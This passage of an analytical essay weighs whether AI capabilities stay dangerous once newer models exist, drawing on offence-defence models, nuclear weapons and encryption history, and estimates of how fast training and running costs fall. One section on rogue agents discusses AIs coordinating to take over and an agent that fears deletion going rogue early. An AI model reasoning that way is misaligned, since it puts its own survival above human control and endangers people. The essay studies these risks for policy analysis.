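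Their model of software works in a similar way. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, neither more than ten, the attacker can expect *A* × (10 − *D*)/10 zero days. The table applies this formula to an attacker who matches the defender's effort and to one who makes half as much.

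| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker matches it | Zero days if the attacker makes half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Software is *offence-dominant* when both sides are still finding few flaws, meaning that equal gains help attackers more than defenders. Beyond five units, equal gains help defenders more, and an attacker gets nothing against a defender who has found every flaw.

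The last column is the most relevant to trailing models. As the defender's effort rises from 2 to 5, its lead over the weaker attacker grows from 1 to 2.5, yet the attacker ends up with more zero days. A defender can therefore become less safe even as its lead grows. Finding every flaw eventually protects the defender, and after that the size of its lead no longer matters.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the program gains no new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. New code breaks the first assumption, and if AI helps people write a lot of it, defenders may never reach the bottom of the table. The second is probably too pessimistic. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender will already have found more of the flaws that the attacker discovers. Such overlap seems especially likely when the attacker uses an older version of the defender's model.

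The pattern doesn't apply everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, fully protecting any single point stops attacks there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can protect every point. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps. Fourth, the overall attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point and otherwise fails.

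Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and both sides fire ten missiles, about five attacking missiles get through. If both sides fire a thousand, about 500 do. A defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So if both sides invest more, the damage increases.

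### Software, pathogens and rogue agents

Software exploitation is a contest when someone maintains the software. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code, usually before an attacker does, and even a very capable attacker can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. But defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. A hospital device that no longer gets updates stays as weak as it was, so attacks on it are a one-sided harm, and an old model that can break into it today will still be able to in five years.

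Toner treats infrastructure hacking as dangerous once models reach a fixed level of capability, while people who reply to her say defenders will have newer models. Both can be right because some defenders keep up and others don't, and they disagree partly about how many power and water companies do. Toner also mentions that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would let attackers gain on defenders without a new model. A commenter on her essay adds that "automation isn't automatic", so defenders who have the best model still have to prepare before it protects them.

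Engineered pathogens are much closer to a one-sided harm. People's immune systems don't improve when AI does, and a single release can spread. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, but defenders probably can't meet the condition of protecting every point by developing one vaccine at a time, because an attacker can choose or design another pathogen. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as masks or broad antiviral drugs, come closer to meeting that condition.

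Toner reports a biological version of that reply, in which people could use Claude 5's knowledge to produce vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. This might work if the vaccine arrived before most people were infected, but that depends more on factories and logistics than on which model is more capable. Until vaccines can be made and delivered much faster, an old model that can guide someone to a pandemic pathogen should count as dangerous, whatever newer models can do.

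Takeover by agents is the most disputed of the three. The danger seems to depend on relative strength, because an agent would have to overpower everyone who resists.

Yet taking over may not require the most capable system. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could win if they coordinated against people and came to outnumber them and control more resources. That depends less on whether a model is the newest than on how much computing power its copies can get. Millions of copies of a trailing model in large data centres might be enough, even after a better model had replaced it, though a copy on a few stolen chips would not be. Newer models would be a defence against those copies only if they stayed on people's side.

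*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why agents might also attack before they have a good chance of winning. An agent that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may overestimate its chances, or want something well short of world domination. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which knows its developers will replace it within months may have to go rogue at the first opportunity. Most such attempts would presumably fail, which favours the contest view, and some would give useful warning. But if many people run copies of an open-weight model, there may be many attempts, and the calculation about a thousand actors then applies to agents as well as to terrorists.

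The two models also overlap when a rogue agent can use a one-sided weapon. An agent that can make a pathogen may only have to release it, or threaten to, even if the defenders have a better model, because that model can't vaccinate the population overnight. Byrnes is pessimistic about such imbalances and concludes that the only workable answers may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or defending the world with friendly AGIs that do not submit to human correction. Someone who accepts the strategy-stealing assumption would expect a rogue with few resources to gain little influence, but would still have to explain what stops it from doing a great deal of damage.

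## Nuclear weapons and encryption as precedents

The atomic bomb is probably the clearest historical example of a capability that stays dangerous after better versions exist. A bomb like the ones the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 would still destroy the centre of a city, whether or not other countries have stronger weapons.

Later nuclear weapons were far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A Los Alamos report, *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, estimates that the Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT and the Nagasaki bomb as much as 21,000. Both were fission bombs, which split heavy atoms. Thermonuclear weapons, which also fuse light atoms, arrived within a decade. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), the largest American test released 15 megatons (million tons) in 1954, a thousand times as much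 as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba reached 50 megatons in 1961. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), the largest warhead that the United States had deployed in 2021 had a yield of 1.2 megatons, still 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The development of larger bombs did not make the first ones less deadly. Wellerstein (2020) explains in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* that the total number of deaths is probably unknowable, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki* (2016) gives a range of 45,000 to 75,000 for the immediate aftermath in that city. A government with a Tsar Bomba could not have used it to shield Nagasaki. It could only have threatened to retaliate, which can deter attackers who have something to lose.

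Whether a bomb reaches its target depends more on the defender's technology. Modern air defences would probably shoot down a bomber from 1945, but someone with an old bomb can deliver it with a newer aircraft or a truck.

### What a few bombs do for a weak state

North Korea may have assembled around 60 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 12,187 that SIPRI estimates exist worldwide. Russia and the United States have almost 86%, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*.

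A small nuclear arsenal is dangerous even when other countries have much stronger ones. Any government that considers invading North Korea has to consider losing Seoul or Tokyo. North Korea says it has tested a hydrogen bomb, but a few simple fission bombs would probably have deterred an invasion about as well.

Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, fought Israel and the United States in 2025. SIPRI (2026) lists this in its yearbook summary as one of six conflicts between states that year. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, appears on the list only as Russia's partner against Ukraine. This is weak evidence that nuclear weapons protect North Korea, because its alliance with China and the large amount of artillery it has within range of Seoul may also deter attack.

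Pakistan's case is more mixed. Vision IAS's digest of the yearbook, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), gives Pakistan 170 warheads and India 190, although India spends far more on its armed forces. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. So Pakistan's arsenal did not deter a limited attack, though it may well have helped keep the war short. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says the conflict challenges the logic of nuclear deterrence.

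Both countries are far behind the leading nuclear powers, yet each became much riskier to attack once it could destroy a city.

### Why the bomb spread slowly

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The US Defense Department forecast twelve that year (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Today there are nine, and South Africa has dismantled the six weapons it built.

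Secrecy about the design doesn't explain this. In 1964, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the *Nth Country Experiment* to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a bomb without any secret information. According to newly declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

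They had to design a weapon that, in small numbers, would give "a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrows might have told them whether an idea was any good.

The experiment took three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected. By the end, Dobson and Selden had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. They learned later that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. They concluded that their bomb was credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. A dangerous weapon was therefore much easier to design than the most advanced weapons of the time.

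The experiment doesn't prove that anyone can design a bomb. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, and building it would have required practical skills that people rarely learn from documents. But the three already knew that a bomb was possible, which gave them an advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Developers trying to match a frontier AI model have the same advantage.

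A small country would have lacked fissile material, the specially prepared uranium or plutonium that explodes. The experiment's cost estimate for a typical complex to produce it was about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The design had taken about three person-years. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

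### How centrifuges weakened the barrier

Even this barrier has become easier to overcome. During the Second World War, the American plants that enriched uranium (concentrated the form that bombs need) used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fitted into a school cafeteria and enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. By 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. These comparisons come from the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

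The difference was the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates uranium far more efficiently than the wartime methods did. The National Security Archive (2012) documents that, over fifty years earlier, officials and contractors of the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that determined countries could use centrifuges to enrich uranium secretly. In 1960, the United States asked its European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. This was an attempt to restrict research that makes a dangerous capability cheaper, much like the ban on AI research that Scher and colleagues propose.

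If Kemp is right, the American initiative to keep centrifuge technology secret did not work for long. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts, and that a secret programme is extremely difficult to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s. That would mean the technical barrier lasted another ten to thirty years after the initiative, though it is hard to tell how much of that delay was due to secrecy.

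Kemp's evidence is the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 20 states that built enrichment plants, 13 of them without outside help, and says several of the others could have done the same. He compares Kemp's view to that of Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, who warned in the 1940s that technical controls could only be a temporary hurdle.

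A good objection to this evidence is that controls may have slowed the countries that caused the most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, even if Sweden and Italy could have ignored them. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that these four countries could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp partly agrees. He doesn't want to abolish the controls, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and thinks they added to the difficulties Libya and perhaps Iraq had in running a research programme. But controls didn't keep Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb.

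### Political restraint

If many countries could have built nuclear weapons, something other than inability must explain why they didn't. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had plants for enriching uranium or for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Ten of them, including South Africa, built nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most capable states seem satisfied with being able to build a bomb if they ever need one.

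He suggests that they would rather keep their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, especially if nobody is threatening them. Norms also matter, and almost every state has signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jenkins adds that the parties to the treaty benefit from their neighbours' restraint, and that a latecomer might be attacked before its weapons are ready. In a paper for a US Air Force research institute, Kincade similarly thought that political decisions inside potential nuclear states mattered at least as much as the suppliers' controls.

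It is hard to say how much countries' restraint has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp leaves the causes of restraint to other researchers, and part of the argument that restraint mattered is that technical barriers seem too weak to explain why so few countries have the bomb. Still, it's hard to see what else kept Sweden from building one. Restraint can also weaken. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and SIPRI reports that some countries without nuclear weapons appear to be giving them a larger role in their defence plans.

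### How closely AI resembles nuclear weapons

Toner uses a thought experiment to explain why controls on AI would work differently from controls on nuclear weapons. In it, advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small weapon needs and how enriched that uranium must be. At first, a government could watch large stocks of uranium and the few advanced plants. Later it would have to watch smaller and smaller stocks and plants. Eventually it would have to investigate everybody with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

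Toner thinks AI resembles this imaginary world. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Real nuclear technology, she writes, has fortunately not developed in this way. The contrast is less sharp than she suggests, because the centrifuge did shrink enrichment plants from the size of a city to the size of a cafeteria. But the amount of material in each bomb did not fall towards zero, and uranium in the ground is still useless until someone enriches it. The change also took decades, so a government that tightened its controls in 1960 had time to negotiate a treaty before most countries could build a centrifuge. AI developers who trail the frontier by a few months leave governments no such time.

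In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, they argue, because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. They expect that any limits on the spread of dangerous AI would constantly erode, and that governments would respond with ever stricter rules, such as licences for publishing models or limits on where researchers may travel.

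Training AI still depends on the chips that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track, so the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck seems too strong for training. It is much more convincing for published models. A country that obtained the Livermore design would still have had to make fissile material for every bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model with a dangerous skill already has the result of the expensive training and can copy it as often as they like.

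For some harms, though, even a very capable model is more like the Livermore design than a finished bomb. A person who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on guarding those. Their proposals include stricter screening of orders to companies that make synthetic biological material. Guarding these inputs is sensible, but it is probably a weaker barrier than guarding uranium, because laboratories worldwide use much of the same equipment for ordinary research, and a pathogen can reproduce once made. A hacker needs only a computer and a connection to the target.

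### Whether deterrence works on small groups and agents

Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about why states want nuclear weapons. Someone might similarly conclude that if dangerous AI models are going to spread anyway, governments should persuade and deter the people who get them.

It is reasonable to hope that states will abstain from nuclear weapons. A state has cities it doesn't want to lose and allies and trading partners who can punish it, and there are few enough states for diplomats to deal with each one. About two thirds of the 31 countries with the relevant nuclear plants abstained, which left ten nuclear powers. If 100,000 people had an equally destructive capability and 99.9% of them abstained, that would still leave 100 people who did not.

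Most of Kemp's reasons for restraint also don't apply to a small group. A terrorist cell has no security guarantee to lose and may welcome the world's condemnation. Fear of retaliation did not stop Aum Shinrikyo or Al-Qaeda from seeking nuclear weapons, and their failure to get them is better explained by the difficulty of obtaining one than by deterrence. Few terrorist groups have both technical skill and a lot of resources, but Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, said decades later that it was "certainly possible" for a group with both to build a bomb.

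Dynamite is a better example of what happens when small groups can easily get a new weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that its invention led to widespread terrorism, which encouraged the US government to expand surveillance. Society survived, but a stick of dynamite can't kill a city's population. Toner grants that there are enough malicious people for governments to expect attempted attacks with AI, so she relies on better defences rather than deterrence.

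It is less clear what would deter an AI agent. Threats work only if the agent cares about what it could lose, and nobody can be sure what a misaligned agent cares about. It may not mind losing one copy if others are running elsewhere. An agent that had built up property and wanted to keep it might respond to threats much as a state does, but by then it would already be powerful.

### Encryption

Encryption is a precedent that turned out better than nuclear weapons. It turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. For about three decades after the Second World War, governments had a near-monopoly on the strongest methods, partly because using them required special machines or very expensive computers. In the late 1970s, academic researchers published their own methods, including RSA, which three researchers at MIT had invented. British intelligence had found similar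 methods a few years earlier and kept them secret.

Publication alone didn't end the monopoly, because few people had computers that could run RSA at a useful speed. That changed around the early 1990s, when personal computers became fast enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan recount how the US government tried to keep control of encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring backdoors so that officials could always read private messages. It also used an arms export law to open a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually reversed these restrictions. Online shopping and banking now depend on encryption, though criminals use it too.

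Kapoor and Narayanan tell this story as a warning against heavy restrictions on new technology. But losing control of encryption was tolerable largely because encryption protects people. If the encryption is well designed, an attacker can do no better than try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the user's. If computers become a thousand times cheaper, users can restore the same level of safety by adding ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Cheap computing therefore helped ordinary users far more than it helped codebreakers.

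Longer encryption keys can offset the codebreaking advantage of faster computers. If they couldn't, banks and governments would have become less secure each year as computers improved, and the attempt to control encryption software would look much wiser in hindsight. People can't strengthen their immune systems as easily as they can lengthen a key, so encryption is a poor guide to AI that helps make pathogens.

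The encryption precedent may apply better to hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that tools which find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and that they became mainly defensive because defenders used them on their own code. They concede that the early internet was much less secure, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Even with encryption, old systems didn't become stronger on their own, and a message recorded when keys were short is still just as easy to break, whatever keys people use today.

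### What it takes to guard a threshold

Nuclear weapons show that a fixed danger threshold can exist, which settles one part of the dispute over premise 2. The first atomic bombs would still be catastrophic eighty years later, even though the most powerful weapons built since were a thousand times stronger. Encryption shows that a capability governments treat as a weapon may have no such threshold, so the spread of a technology isn't alarming in itself.

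In both cases, governments could control access only as long as people needed something scarce. Encryption required computing power, and control collapsed once millions of people had enough of it at home. Nuclear weapons required fissile material, which became easier to produce with centrifuges but remained difficult, and political restraint partly made up for the loss of control.

For AI, the scarce input is again mostly computing power, this time for training. Relying on that scarcity is risky. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if the main defence is keeping models out of the wrong hands, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it.

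## How an AI capability becomes cheaper after it first appears

A frontier capability reaches trailing actors as training and running models become cheaper, and when developers publish model weights or thieves steal them. These changes take anywhere from an afternoon to years.

### Chips, methods and weights

Chips improve slowly and fairly predictably. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, hardware improvements alone would take more than 13 years to make a training run a hundred times cheaper. Newer chips also help only people who can buy or rent them. In May 2026, AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeded supply, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

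Better methods reduce the number of operations a training run needs. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If chip performance per dollar had doubled every two years, that alone would have cut the cost only to about $250, so most of the saving probably came from better methods. Language models also became cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

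A trailing actor can use a better method only if it knows about it, and frontier developers now publish much less about their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when secrets leak, employees change jobs, or somebody else has the same idea.

Most of these gains are small, but a few are large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computation, sometimes twice as much, and once in a while ten times as much. If a tenfold improvement leaked, it would help trailing actors nearly as much as seven years of better chips.

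Weights can spread much more suddenly. When a developer publishes them, the cost of obtaining the model falls within a day from the price of a training run to the price of a download. A single company can decide to do this, and the people who download the model don't need to know how to train one. Stealing weights takes more skill, and Pilz and colleagues mention rival companies, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Governments can't use trends in training costs to predict when weights will be published or stolen.

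Developers can also sell access to a model while keeping the weights on their own computers. This spreads a capability just as quickly, but the developer can still block customers who misuse it.

### The cost of repeating a training run

Suppose that a dollar buys *h* times as much computation each year and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year. A run that first cost *C*₀ then costs, after *t* years:

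*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / (*h* × *a*)^*t*

Say a developer spends $100 million on the first model that has some dangerous skill. Once a similar run costs $1 million, many companies and some criminal groups could pay for it. If chips don't improve, so that *h* is 1, the cost takes ln 100 / ln *a* years to fall that far. The table shows the result for four published estimates of *a*, first without chip improvement and then with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years, which makes *h* about 1.41.

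| Yearly gain from better methods | Years from $100 million to $1 million, methods alone | With better chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Chips make a difference of a year if methods improve slowly and hardly any if methods improve fast. The estimate of *a*, the yearly rate at which methods improve, matters far more, including for plans to restrict AI. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at a hundredth of the banned amount of computation. If the treaty's ban on research failed, developers could repeat a banned run without monitoring after 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, but after only 1.7 years if they improved 16-fold a year.

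The formula covers only the computation for the final training run and leaves out what a developer pays for staff, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that a trailing actor knows the current methods. It therefore gives roughly the earliest date at which a competent team could repeat the result, unless outsiders obtain the weights first.

### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others. It covered only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar figures from other sources, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year.

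Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI) become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to compare old and new models directly. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

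*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here, *k* is how much a model gains from additional computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement of that size without better methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much computation (*e*^(0.297/0.168)).

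The result depends heavily on *k*. If extra computation helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first generation of Llama models implies a fivefold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

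The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the minimum training computation used to reach each score fell as new models appeared. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

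This method needs fewer assumptions, but the trend for each score is based on eight models at most. The computation needed to reach one score fell about 30,000-fold a year, while for another it fell only about twofold. Grok 3, which had an enormous training run, was the first model in the data to reach the score with the 30,000-fold fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation, but Scher says nobody had improved the methods tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another inefficient model, Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the high averages. When Scher left both out, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

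The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. To measure it, researchers must estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to produce a model as good as today's best. Nobody trains that model, so they extrapolate, as Ho and colleagues do with *k*. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the computation needed to repeat a known result, and anyone who knows how much computation went into each model can observe it directly.

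Later developers can catch up much faster than the frontier advances. They already know that the result is possible, as the physicists at Livermore knew about the bomb, and they may know how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, in which existing models help train new ones. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training run, while Scher included them because developers will normally use distillation.

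Catch-up is the right measure for trailing actors, and Scher is right to include distillation as long as those actors have a stronger model to learn from. The commenter still thinks his method overstates progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also do more computation for each answer, which shifts some of the work from training to running. But the commenter agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

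Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold, the $100 million run costs $1 million after two years. The same drop takes 6.6 years at twofold and 1.2 years at fiftyfold. The evidence is too weak to rule out either, but a government that counts on four years to prepare is relying on the slow end of the estimates.

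### Where the gains come from

A tenfold efficiency gain every year seems too large to come from new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, even though the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data.

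Good data can be expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A trailing actor that learns their algorithms but can't get similar data may therefore see only part of the gain. Distillation is a cheap substitute for that data, but it makes the trailing actor dependent on the leaders.

Another likely reason is that some methods save more computation in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed less computation than the older design it replaced, by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 in runs of 3 × 10^16. Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion from a review of published models and small tests of its own. Three methods that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain on the team's small model. The transformer and related advances brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, but only with a lot of computation.

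If this pattern holds for today's models, a small laboratory would find new methods harder to discover than a large company would, and would benefit less from them. But a company in second place could benefit greatly. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's results to better methods, the most important of which work best at scale.

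The experiments were small, however. The transformer comparison used at most 10^18 operations, while some frontier models have taken more than 10^25. Researchers don't know how much of the pattern holds at that larger scale.

### Who reaches a capability first

Leaders also benefit from cheaper training. Pilz and colleagues draw a rising curve on a graph, with a developer's spending on computation on the horizontal axis and the resulting model's performance on the vertical axis. As chips and methods improve, the curve shifts left, which they call the access effect, and up, which they call the performance effect.

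In the example of developers with large and moderate budgets, an individual eventually reaches the same capability too, but by then both of the others are well beyond it. The cost formula gives the time lag between such developers. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget, but the same chips and methods, can match the leader's earlier capability once training becomes a hundred times cheaper. If only methods improve, this takes 2.6 years when efficiency grows sixfold a year and 1.7 years when it grows 16-fold. The leader's advantage in *effective compute*, which is computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, remains a hundredfold as long as neither developer changes its budget. Faster progress therefore shortens the diffusion lag even if followers never get closer in effective compute.

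Pilz and colleagues infer that large investors will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. The biggest companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else, and they can hire the researchers most likely to find better methods. The inference seems right for general-purpose models, but a company may fail to notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, when attackers may be among those who find them.

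The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model now adds almost nothing, and anyone can match the leaders. Some dangerous tasks may be similar. Once a model can reliably guide somebody through making a particular pathogen, a more capable model adds little to the harm that pathogen can do, but cheaper training still increases the number of people who have a model that can help them make it.

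### What it costs to run a model

Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still pays to run it. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge per million tokens. The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes times the price per token. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

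According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports a faster decline for a fixed level of capability, that of GPT-4. The price of a million output tokens at that level fell from about $60 in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later, or more than sixfold a year. The paper warns that some companies with spare capacity were selling below cost to attract customers. A trailing actor who runs a downloaded model on its own chips does not get this subsidy.

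In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices, Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the estimated fall took place in 2025, and the adjusted price was roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026.

One reason for the difference is that Zhu's index covers models of every quality and price, while most other estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given capability level, which is the one that matters to a trailing actor. But even the lowest price for a model above the middle of the market's January 2025 capability range fell by only about 37% a year. Models that still count as dangerous are probably well above that level, where prices may fall faster. For models above the 75th percentile, the lowest price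 fell by about 57% a year.

Prices per token can also be misleading, because a model that is cheaper to train may need more tokens. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much computation to train and did better on benchmarks. It cost about as much per token but used many more tokens, so it was more expensive to run.

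Sometimes a capability becomes cheaper even though the price per token rises, because newer models need far fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. The total cost fell about threefold, which implies that the price per token almost tripled.

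The best measure would be the cost of completing the same task over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. The decline was almost 32-fold a year for the highest-performing models and only about 1.7-fold for the weakest. The paper also finds that some of the apparent progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so a new record doesn't mean the same work has become affordable.

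In a newer study, which Zhu discusses, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate an even faster decline, with the cost of a given level of performance falling about thirteenfold a year since 2023 if users always choose the cheapest option.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The data included only one count of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and covered just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from the August version of the paper. The revised paper is therefore no evidence against a rapid fall in the price per task, but it does give a good reason not to infer one from token prices.

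### Why a free agent may be expensive to run

An autonomous agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot because it reads files and web pages, checks its results and retries after failures, perhaps for days. The largest open-weight models also need several high-end chips to run at a useful speed.

Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens a day and a million tokens cost $1. One copy then costs $3,650 a year to run, which many criminals could afford, but a thousand copies cost $3.65 million. If prices fell by 40% a year, a thousand copies would still cost about $790,000 a year after three years. If prices fell tenfold a year, they would cost less than $4,000.

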